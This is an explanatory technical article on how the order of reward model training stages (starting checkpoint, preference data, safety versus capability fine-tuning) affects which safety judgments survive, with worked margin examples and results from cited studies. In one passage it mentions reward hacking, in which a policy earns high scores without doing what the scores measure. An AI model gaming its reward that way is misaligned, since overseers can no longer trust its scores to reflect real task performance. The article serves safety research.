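# How the order of reward model training stages shapes which safety judgments survive

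## What a reward model learns, and what counts as a training stage

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for better answers. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model that can only continue text into an assistant. People, or other AI systems, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to reproduce those comparisons. Developers then train a second language model, the policy, to write answers that score well. In this step, human judgment reaches the policy only through the scores, so wrong scores on answers to dangerous requests train the policy to respond wrongly to them.

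Developers usually train the same reward model weights on several datasets in sequence, and each new dataset can disturb what the model learned from earlier ones. The model may rank a refusal above a bomb recipe after training on one dataset and below it after training on the next. The model should also rank a useful answer above a needless refusal, and later training can undo that ranking too.

### From a pair of answers to a loss

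Most reward models begin as language models. A language model turns text into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and uses that list to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Engineers usually convert a model that already follows instructions into a reward model by adding a linear layer on top that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. This number is the answer's score, r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩, where h is the hidden representation of prompt x followed by answer y, and u holds the weights of the new layer. Training usually adjusts the language model as well as u, so any stretch of training can change the score of any answer.

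Each preference pair in the training data consists of a prompt, an answer that a rater chose and an answer that the rater rejected. The margin m is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the margin into the probability that a rater would prefer the chosen answer, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m). Training minimises −log σ(m), averaged over all pairs. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change it. A refusal's score therefore means little without the score of the alternative.

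Suppose a user asks how to make a toxic gas from household cleaners. The chosen answer is a refusal that explains the danger, and the rejected answer is the recipe. After a stage of safety training, the margin is 2. Two later stages on other data lower it to 0.1 and then to −0.1.

| Margin | Probability that raters prefer the refusal | Loss | Ranked correctly? | Share of refusals after policy training |
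|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | yes | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | yes | 23% |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | no | 4% |

Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, is the share of pairs with a positive margin (a tie normally counts as half). On this pair, accuracy stays perfect through the first drop and falls to zero at the second, which is a flip. The loss rises by 0.52 in the first drop, before accuracy changes, and by only 0.10 in the second.

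The last column shows why that matters. In RLHF the policy maximises its expected score minus a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally the policy's own starting point. Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). The odds of refusing rather than supplying the recipe are therefore the starting odds times e^(m/β). The table assumes that β = 0.1, that the policy at first refuses this request one time in ten, and that refusing and supplying the recipe are the only possible answers. With a margin of 0.1, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly, but the fully trained policy supplies the recipe more than three times in four.

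These figures depend on the scale of the rewards. Many pipelines normalise rewards before use, so a stage that shrank every margin by the same factor would do little harm. A stage is dangerous when it shrinks a safety margin but leaves the margins for length or style unchanged.

A small margin also slows the policy's learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are for answers the current policy is likely to write. For the toxic-gas prompt it is p(1 − p)m², where p is the policy's chance of refusing and m is the margin. At p = 0.1, reducing the margin from 2 to 0.1 cuts the variance by a factor of 400, from 0.36 to 0.0009. One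 such prompt among thousands would not hold up the whole run, but its contribution to the policy's gradient would nearly vanish. In the extreme case of the theorem, a policy learns more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that gets almost every ranking wrong. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that gives one policy's answers very different scores may give another's nearly equal ones.

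### The stages

A stage is a stretch of training with its own data and settings that starts from the weights the previous stretch left. A reward model may pass through four kinds, in this order:

1. Pretraining and instruction tuning of the starting checkpoint, the language model whose weights the reward model takes over. Recent checkpoints have often gone through preference training and reinforcement learning too. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from several successive checkpoints of one such pipeline.
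2. Broad preference training, on a large and mixed collection of pairs. Here the scalar output first acquires a meaning.
3. A smaller stage on high-quality pairs, usually with a lower learning rate. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a production reward model that went through about 4 million lower-quality samples and then about 350,000 better ones.
4. Updates on new policy outputs, once the policy has begun to write answers unlike those in the original pairs.

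Many reward models skip the third or fourth, and some developers keep safety in a separate reward model. The fourth also comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. *Cooper* (2025) updates one reward model continuously while the policy trains, so the weights still reflect earlier training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) instead collects new comparisons in each round and retrains from the same initial checkpoint, so its later rounds are not new stages under the definition above. In that scheme, an old safety judgment survives if the old pairs are still in the data, and the order of the rounds can matter only by affecting which pairs remain.

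### Forgetting, distribution shift and curriculum

Forgetting is a drop in performance on an earlier stage's task after a later stage of training. For example, in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on preferences about verbosity and then on preferences about coherence. After the second stage, its accuracy on the verbosity pairs had fallen from 86.1% to 80.1%.

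Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts and answers a model trained on and those it now has to score. A reward model that learned from curt refusals and plain recipes may misjudge a policy that has started to apologise before giving the recipe. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF itself causes this shift, because optimising the policy moves its answers away from those in the preference data. As the policy improves, its answers to a prompt also become closer in quality to one another, and *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that an evaluator trained on earlier, more varied answers then gives a weaker signal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats distribution shift as a key trigger of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what the scores were supposed to measure.

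Forgetting and distribution shift can affect the policy in the same way, because in both cases unsafe answers start to score well, but they need different remedies. Forgetting changes the reward model's weights and lowers its accuracy on the old test pairs, whereas distribution shift leaves that accuracy intact and may occur with the weights unchanged.

A curriculum is a deliberate order of training data, usually from easy to hard. A safety curriculum might begin with pairs that compare a refusal with a full recipe, then move on to pairs of two refusals, one of which reveals a key ingredient.

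### DPO as a stand-in for a reward model

Much of the research on training order never trains a separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. Their derivation takes the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

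Here π is the trained model, π_ref is its reference, and Z(x) is a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. The Z term cancels because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. DPO's implicit reward is the remaining term, β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the reference's. The margin m between the two answers' implicit rewards goes into the same loss, −log σ(m).

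A language model trained with DPO is formally also a reward model, trained on the same kind of data and with the same loss as one with a scalar output. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the implicit form can represent every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. If a second DPO stage shrinks the margins learned in the first, that is a reason to expect the same risk in a scalar reward model, but it is a poor guide to how much the margins will shrink or which pairs will be affected.

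One reason is that the two kinds of reward model generalize differently. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived how one training step on a pair changes the score of another answer. With a scalar output, and with the hidden representations held fixed to simplify the algebra, the change is proportional to ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩. An answer's score rises if its representation resembles the chosen answer's more than the rejected one's, whatever words it uses. The change in implicit reward also depends on which tokens the answers share, and a step can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen answer. In a small controlled test, both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models were still always right, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

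Results on realistic data were more mixed. On general chat data, across six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, scalar reward models reached 75.2% accuracy on held-out pairs, against 64.6% for implicit ones. When the answers were paraphrases or translations, the scalar models led by 66.5% to 60.2%. On mathematics and code, which neither kind had trained on, the implicit models led by 72.0% to 62.1%. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had found that implicit models trailed by 3% on average, and by 7% at most, across five out-of-distribution settings. Neither kind is reliably more robust. A later stage on coding data, for example, could plausibly make each kind misjudge different safety pairs, though none of these experiments tested that.

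A second difficulty is that a DPO model generates text, including answers that appear in no training pair, whereas a reward model only scores the answers it is given. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals over other answers, and its refusal rate on a benchmark of unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. DPO rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, and that gap can widen while both probabilities shrink. In this case, the lost probability went to answers that complied. A scalar reward model cannot fail this way, so DPO experiments that score fixed pairs, as Bhandari and colleagues do, are more relevant here than those that count refusals in generated text.

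DPO's implicit reward measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives the toxic-gas recipe 100 times the probability of the refusal, and DPO cuts that to 10 times. With β = 0.1, the implicit margin is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. Because the margin is positive, the pair counts as correct, even though the recipe is still ten times as likely as the refusal. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this reward accuracy from ranking accuracy, which is based on the model's own probabilities. By the second measure, well-known preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets, and DPO rarely reversed a ranking that the reference model had wrong.

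The reference model matters more in sequential training, because experimenters usually reset it at each stage to the model produced by the previous stage, which returns every implicit margin to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m), where m is the margin. This weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.12 at a margin of 2. If an old safety pair had reached a margin of 2 and is mixed into a later DPO stage, it therefore starts with about four times the weight it would have in a scalar reward model, which keeps its margins from stage to stage. Bhandari and colleagues reset the reference for training but measure every checkpoint against the original model. Their accuracy figures therefore give the share of pairs for which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one since the original model, with 50% as the neutral point.

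### Which models supply the evidence

Very few experiments take one reward model, swap the order of two training stages and compare the results. Among studies of scalar reward models for text, Ahrabian and colleagues vary the starting checkpoint, and Wolf and colleagues vary how they combine data from successive rounds. Wolf and colleagues used reward models of only 70 and 160 million parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends an image reward model to the output of newer image generators, and identifies forgetting earlier preferences as the risk of doing this by plain fine-tuning.

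Most direct comparisons of training order use language models trained with DPO. Bhandari and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares both orders of safety and helpfulness training in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters acting as agents. Studies of language models that learn a series of tasks, such as question answering, are less directly relevant. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports from these studies that training on new tasks in sequence erodes safety alignment along with general ability. That finding is about the behaviour of models that write answers, and its percentages cannot be converted into pairwise accuracy for a reward model, which ranks answers.

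## Choosing the model the reward model starts from

Choosing the starting checkpoint is the first decision about training order, because the checkpoint's training comes before all of the reward model's training. Developers usually start from a language model that has just finished supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers, but they can also start from one that has already gone through DPO or reinforcement learning.

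Starting the reward model from a later checkpoint adds stages before its own training but doesn't change the order of the existing stages. Comparing reward models started from different checkpoints can therefore show what an extra stage adds or damages, but not what that stage would have done if it had come later.

### What the checkpoint's own stages add

The comparison is possible because the Allen Institute for AI released the 8-billion-parameter model in its open Tulu 3 family after each of three training stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. All three checkpoints started from Meta's raw pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. Ahrabian and colleagues trained a reward model from each of these four models, using the same data and procedure but tuning the learning rate separately for each. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public set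 of 2,985 preference pairs whose safety category covers both needed and needless refusals.

Their main results come from a different kind of reward model, a regression model, which learns from ratings of single answers on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. It minimises the squared error of its predictions, and its score is a weighted sum of the five predictions. The researchers also trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on preference pairs made from the same answers, but did not start any of them from the raw checkpoint.

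| Starting checkpoint | Safety, regression | Reasoning, regression | Safety, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 64.7 | 79.1 | – | – |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 84.9 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 69.1 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 82.3 | 80.1 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 83.5 | 78.5 | 58.2 | 59.7 |

SFT raised safety accuracy by 20 points. None of the five rated attributes is safety, so most of that gain probably came from the SFT checkpoint rather than the reward model's own training. The gain also does not depend on the Tulu recipe, since starting from two other assistants built on the same raw model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Hermes 3, gave safety accuracies of 84.6 and 83.8.

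The later differences are much smaller. RewardBench has 740 safety pairs, so the drop after DPO is a net loss of 19 pairs, and the gain after reinforcement learning is 9. Ahrabian and colleagues report one score per checkpoint, without error bars. Two models tested on separate samples of 740 pairs would often differ by 2 or 3 points by chance alone. These models all scored the same pairs, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. How much more depends on how many pairs went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, which can't be worked out from the averages.

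The choice of loss mattered far more than DPO or reinforcement learning did. From the same SFT checkpoint, safety accuracy was 84.9 with regression and 59.9 with Bradley-Terry training, which the researchers found unstable and prone to overfitting on this small dataset. Of the 40 chat models they compared, Falcon3-7B-Instruct had the best safety score with regression, 89.7, but it scored 50.5 with Bradley-Terry training, which is about chance. A ranking of starting models under one training method is therefore a poor guide to choosing one for another method.

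The decline in reasoning looks better supported because it is larger, at 7.3 points from SFT to the final checkpoint, and also appears in the Bradley-Terry models. It is odd, though, since the last stage was meant to improve mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that 69% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs are about code, but they do not settle on an explanation.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide an independent check in *RewardBench 2*. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from the same checkpoints on far more data, using about 270,000 pairs from Tulu's own preference collection, 80,000 from the Skywork collection, or both. For each of the benchmark's 450 safety prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%.

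| Preference data | Raw Llama 3.1 8B | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu pairs | – | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Skywork pairs | – | 88.0 | 90.4 | 89.3 |
| Both | 82.7 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 86.4 |

In the bottom row, safety rises clearly after SFT and then falls by nearly 4 points after DPO. This seems to confirm the pattern, but the fall appears only when the two collections are combined. With Skywork pairs alone, the DPO checkpoint scores highest, and with Tulu pairs alone, the three checkpoints score about the same. Each figure also comes from the best of several runs with different settings and random seeds, and the settings alone can change safety by as much as the stages do. When Malik and colleagues trained from the SFT checkpoint on Skywork pairs for one, two and three passes through the data, safety was 91.1, 88.0 and 90.9. For a reward model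 based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a second pass through the Tulu pairs lowered safety from 88.0 to 78.4.

The advantage of an SFT checkpoint over a raw one is well supported for Llama 3.1 8B, but it may not hold for every model family. With the combined data, starting from Qwen's instruction-tuned model gave a lower safety score than starting from its raw version (79.8 against 83.1), though this difference is inconclusive because the score can change by 10 points with an extra pass. It is also unclear whether DPO or reinforcement learning after SFT harms a reward model's safety judgments, so a 3-point lead in another team's results is not a good enough reason for a developer to choose the SFT checkpoint over a later one.

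The Tulu DPO checkpoint was itself trained on the Tulu preference pairs. A reward model that starts from this checkpoint and trains on the same pairs repeats that stage with a different output layer.

### Differences that survive reward training

Two reward models can have similar accuracy on a benchmark and still rank answers outside it differently. Some of that difference comes from the checkpoints they started from.

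*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, which is one way to find the starting model's influence on a reward model. The researchers take a prompt that invites a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer, then sort the tokens by score. That takes about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma 2. Because the search covers every token, it finds the model's true highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. The researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. Variants of "Love" scored highest with the Gemma-based model, and variants of "Freedom" scored highest with the Llama-based one. The method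 can also expose problems closer to safety. Some of the models tested gave very low scores to words for identity groups, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of harmlessness training.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast between love and freedom using a word list from psychology that separates agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "freedom") from communion (relationships, as in "love" or "friends"). Ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

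When scoring words for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect something like a value and not just higher scores for certain words regardless of the question. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. A second word list showed differences on other moral themes, including higher ranks for words about care in the Gemma-based models.

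These public models differ in training data and method as well as in starting checkpoint, so the researchers looked for the same split in the language models underneath. They found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the words, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the raw pretrained ones. They also compared models with a version of DPO's implicit reward. If p and q are the probabilities that two language models give a token, the token's score is

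½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

One of the two language models serves as the reference model, as in DPO. The weight in front of the ratio excludes tokens that neither model would generate, because their tiny probabilities can produce huge ratios. With Gemma as the reference, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

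Christian and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and applied the token search to each one. On 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578.

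At 16 pairs per step, the fourth checkpoint comes after about 64,000 pairs, before the end of the first of two passes through the data. The second pass left the gap about the same, so repeating the same pairs did little. Adding distinct pairs seemed to help, since the final gap shrank as the dataset grew in runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues estimate that closing the gap took about 100,000 pairs, though this estimate rests mostly on the largest pair of runs.

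Two further results suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. A reward model based on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma one. Its gap with the Llama model did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs, and remained after 106,000 pairs from the other source. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also kept a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers had kept the original language-modelling layer and added a penalty that preserves the model's ability to generate text. That penalty may well have preserved the checkpoint's values too, so these two models are weaker evidence about the effect of the amount of data than the 630,000 figure suggests.

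The study establishes that identical preference training can leave two reward models with different values, and that the difference can come from pretraining. However, the experiments rank single words about agency and communion rather than measuring refusals, and the training curves come from one prompt. The controlled models are also small, and the researchers trained them with low-rank adaptation, which restricts how far the weights can move. Full training might erase more of the difference. It is reasonable to worry that a checkpoint's attitude to dangerous requests persists in the same way, but none of these studies has tested this.

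Language models that write answers show a similar pattern. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed eight preference-training runs that combined two starting models, two datasets and two algorithms. They estimated how much weight each model put on being informative and on being kind when giving feedback on something like a bad cake. These weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model appeared to affect the final balance more than the dataset or the algorithm did.

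### A case where the starting model mattered less

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They tested whether a reward model's preference changed when they put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of an answer. Their reward models read two answers together, in both orders, and the preference is the difference between the two scores. Giving the model the same answer twice with different prefixes therefore isolates the effect of the prefix.

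A reward model based on Llama 2 7B and trained on answers from Reddit's legal advice forum preferred an answer that began "I am a woman." to the same answer without that sentence 98.8% of the time. Adding the sentence to the worse answer in each pair cut the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues then investigated where the bias came from by training reward models from seven language models. Before training, they measured each language model's bias by prompting it to say which of two answers was better. The biases differed between models. Flan-T5-Large, for instance, strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models all favoured "woman" over the other gender prefixes and "black" over the other racial ones. After training on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written answers, they preferred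 answers with no prefix. Because the direction of the bias depended on the dataset, the researchers conclude that the bias comes largely from the data.

Kumar and colleagues disagree with Christian and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Both groups saw models from different families move closer together during reward training. Kumar and colleagues mainly report which prefix the models prefer, and their models agreed on that but differed in how strongly they preferred it. On the legal advice data, the average effect of gender prefixes on accuracy ranged from about 5 points for the reward model based on Llama 2 7B to 14 points for the one based on GPT-J, excluding a very small model with low accuracy. The starting model still influenced the size of the bias after the dataset had fixed its direction.

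The task also changes between the measurements, since a language model is prompted to choose between "1" and "2" before training, while the trained reward model produces scores. Some of the apparent convergence could come from this change. Christian and colleagues compare checkpoints of the same reward model with the same method throughout, which makes their account of the change over time more reliable.

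Prefix preferences converged after training on forums with roughly 10,000 examples each, while the agency gap needed about ten times as much data to close, or never closed. A likely explanation is that the preference data are more relevant to the prefixes than to the agency gap. Reddit users often describe themselves when they give advice, so the forum data could teach a reward model something about such phrases. Hardly any preference pair compares "love" with "freedom" as one-word answers, so there the model relies on associations from pretraining. This explanation is a guess, but it is easy to check because Christian and colleagues have released their reward model checkpoints. It would gain support if the prefix preferences of the Llama and Gemma models converged in the same checkpoints where the agency gap persisted.

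The safety results fit it as well. Ahrabian and colleagues trained on a small dataset with no safety ratings, and starting from the raw checkpoint produced 2.3 times as many safety errors as starting from the SFT one. With the roughly 350,000 pairs that Malik and colleagues used, the ratio was 1.7. The benchmarks and losses differ, so the comparison is loose. If the pattern holds, how a reward model scores common kinds of dangerous request will depend mainly on the preference data, and the starting checkpoint will matter most for requests that the data do not cover. Developers are also least likely to have test pairs for those requests.

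When preference data cause a bias, changing the data can reduce it. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of every training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and kept the original labels. The resulting reward models were much less sensitive to the prefixes, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Training with racial prefixes also reduced sensitivity to gender prefixes, and vice versa.

### What to record before training

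The record should start with the checkpoint's exact version and the training stages it has been through, with the data for each stage where the developer has published it. The name "Llama 3.1 8B" alone is not enough, since the raw model and its fine-tuned descendants differed by 20 points on safety. It should also include whether any of the planned preference pairs or the test pairs appeared in those stages.

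The checkpoint's relationship to the policy should also be stated. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one policy, the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy initially averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Most reward models built on Tulu checkpoints and trained on Tulu pairs, alone or with Skywork's, raised that average to about 60. Those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, although they had the highest benchmark scores of the group. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so sharing that origin with the policy was not enough to produce the larger gain. The experiment covers one policy and does not report safety separately, but it is a reason to try a checkpoint from the policy's own line before a higher-scoring one from elsewhere. Reward models also rank text from their own starting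 model's family somewhat higher than other reward models do, so the answers used to test them should come from several families.

Next, the developer needs a baseline for the safety judgments themselves. A new scalar layer can't provide one, because its weights are arbitrary before training. The developer can instead ask the language model which of two answers is better, presenting each pair in both orders as Kumar and colleagues did, or compare the probabilities it gives to a refusal and to a harmful answer. The second method needs an average per token, because otherwise a long recipe will look less probable than a short refusal just because of its length. Neither measure is on the same scale as a reward model's margin, but both help the developer compare candidate checkpoints and later tell whether a wrong ranking was there from the start.

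A short pilot run compares the candidates more directly. The developer trains a reward model from each candidate on the same small set of pairs, using the loss planned for the real run and at least three random seeds, then scores the safety pairs with each reward model. A difference between candidates deserves attention only if it is large relative to the spread between seeds. Published benchmark scores can shorten the list of candidates before the pilot. Ahrabian and colleagues found that four benchmarks (two on coding, one on toxic language and one on following instructions) combined with model size identified the best starting models better than any single benchmark did.

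The last item is a checkpoint from early in the real run. In the controlled Llama and Gemma runs, most of the change came within the first 4,000 steps. A developer who saves only the final weights cannot tell whether the model never had a judgment or learned it and then lost it.

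## Placing safety training before or after capability training

After choosing the checkpoint, the developer must decide whether to train the reward model on safety pairs before or after pairs on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The most direct evidence comes from language models that answer questions, because researchers have trained the same model in both orders.

### One model, both orders

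Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then on a capability task, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. They used the raw pretrained model because a chat version might have refused some of the questions. They crossed three safety tasks with three capability tasks and averaged each result over three random seeds. The safety tasks were:

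- ToxiGenQA, in which the model labels statements about 13 demographic groups as toxic or not toxic.
- BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for QA), a set of multiple-choice questions about people. In half of the training questions the context does not settle the answer, and the right choice is an option such as "Can't answer".
- SaFeRDialogues, in which someone objects to an unsafe remark and the model writes a graceful reply. A separate classifier checks the reply for toxicity.

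The capability tasks were the easy set of ARC (school science questions with four options), CommonsenseQA (five options) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no). The paper's main text gives 2,261 examples for every task, but its dataset summary lists about 2,240 training examples for five of them and 6,306 for SaFeRDialogues, so differences between that task and the others may partly reflect the amount of training data.

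The table gives the forgetting in percentage points of accuracy.

| Safety task | Capability task | Safety points lost when safety came first | Capability points lost when capability came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | ARC | 43.45 | 1.02 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA | 46.85 | 16.87 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 13.52 | 7.37 |
| ToxiGenQA | ARC | 6.87 | 0.10 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA | 3.98 | −0.05 |
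| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.05 | 9.29 |
| SaFeRDialogues | ARC | 3.21 | 0.38 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 4.36 | −1.00 |

In all nine pairs, the safety task lost more performance when trained first than the capability task did. The gap was widest for BBQ and ARC. BBQ accuracy fell to 54.56% after training on ARC, while ARC accuracy barely changed after training on BBQ.

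Later safety training sometimes reduced capability, though. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell 16.87 points after training on BBQ. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA 2.0 fell 9.29 points after training on ToxiGenQA, but it had only reached about 61% on a task where guessing earns about 50%, so the model lost more than four-fifths of its lead over guessing. In the reverse order, the model lost about nine-tenths of its lead on ToxiGenQA. For that pair, the second stage erased most of the gains from the first in either order, and the raw point losses exaggerate the difference between the two orders.

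Developers care more about the final model than about forgetting. Averaged over the nine pairs, training safety last gave a final model that was 17.8 points better on the safety task and 3.5 points worse on the capability task than training capability last. That favours training safety last if those are the only two choices. Ung and colleagues did not test mixing the two tasks in one stage, which might have done better than either order.

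### Do shared answer formats explain the loss?

Ung and colleagues suggest that capability accuracy survived partly because many tasks share a question-and-answer format, so training on the second task did not disturb the response style learned from the first. Judging by their figures, a shared format can also do harm.

BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA all require the model to end its response with "The best answer is" and a letter. ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 both require one of two verdicts on a short text. The three pairs of safety and capability datasets with matching formats lost 43, 47 and 38 points of safety accuracy, while the other six pairs lost between 1 and 14. Capability losses followed the same pattern more weakly, averaging 9 points in the matching pairs and 1 point in the rest.

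Much of the asymmetry may come from models no longer abstaining on BBQ and have little to do with safety as such. A model can answer ARC and CommonsenseQA questions correctly without ever choosing "Can't answer", so training on them may teach it always to pick a substantive option. On a test split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that never abstains would get about half right, which is close to the 54.56% and 51.16% that the models scored on BBQ after these two tasks. Ung and colleagues also mention that their models generally do much worse on the unanswerable questions. Learning to abstain does little damage to ARC performance, since ARC has no "Can't answer" option.

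The published averages do not separate the two kinds of question after each stage, which makes my inference useful but also hard to verify.

Adding harmless but unanswerable questions to the second stage would test this explanation. If BBQ accuracy then held steady, the original drop was mostly due to losing the tendency to abstain.

All stages of reward model training share one output format, a single score, so a later stage can affect safety judgments learned earlier. If a later stage consists of coding pairs in which the complete program always beats the answer that gives up, the reward model could learn to prefer fuller answers in general. This could lower its scores for refusals, which are usually less full. An easy precaution would be to include some coding pairs in which declining or asking for clarification is right.

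### The curvature account

Ung and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the shape of the loss around the weights that the first stage reaches. Call those weights θ, and let Δθ be the change that the second stage makes to them. For a small change, the loss on the first task is approximately

L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each direction. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes. If the first stage has trained to a minimum, g is close to zero and the middle term drops out, so the rise in loss is about ½ΔθᵀHΔθ. This is at most ½ρ‖Δθ‖², where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of H, the largest curvature in any direction, and ‖Δθ‖ is the distance the weights moved.

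Take a model with two weights, a curvature of 200 along the first and 2 along the second, and a second stage that moves the weights a distance of 0.1:

- Moving only the first weight raises the loss by ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1.
- Moving only the second raises it by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01.
- Moving both equally raises it by about 0.5.

The bound is 1 in every case, because it assumes the worst-case direction. At a wider minimum, with ρ = 20, the bound falls to 0.1. Halving the distance divides the bound by four. For comparison, the toxic-gas pair flipped after its loss had risen by about 0.6.

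To test this explanation, the researchers estimated ρ after training on each task, using 50 training examples. Training on BBQ and ToxiGenQA ended at much sharper minima than training on the capability tasks, but training on SaFeRDialogues, the least forgotten of the three safety tasks, did not. Across tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variance in average forgetting (R² = 0.85, p ≤ 0.01).

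That is a strong correlation, but it covers only six tasks, and the two sharp ones account for much of it. Curvature after the first task cannot explain why ToxiGenQA lost 4 points after CommonsenseQA and 38 after CommonsenseQA 2.0, since the first stage was the same. The difference has to come from how far the second stage moved the weights, or in which direction. A clash between answer formats could affect the direction, so the curvature and format explanations are compatible.

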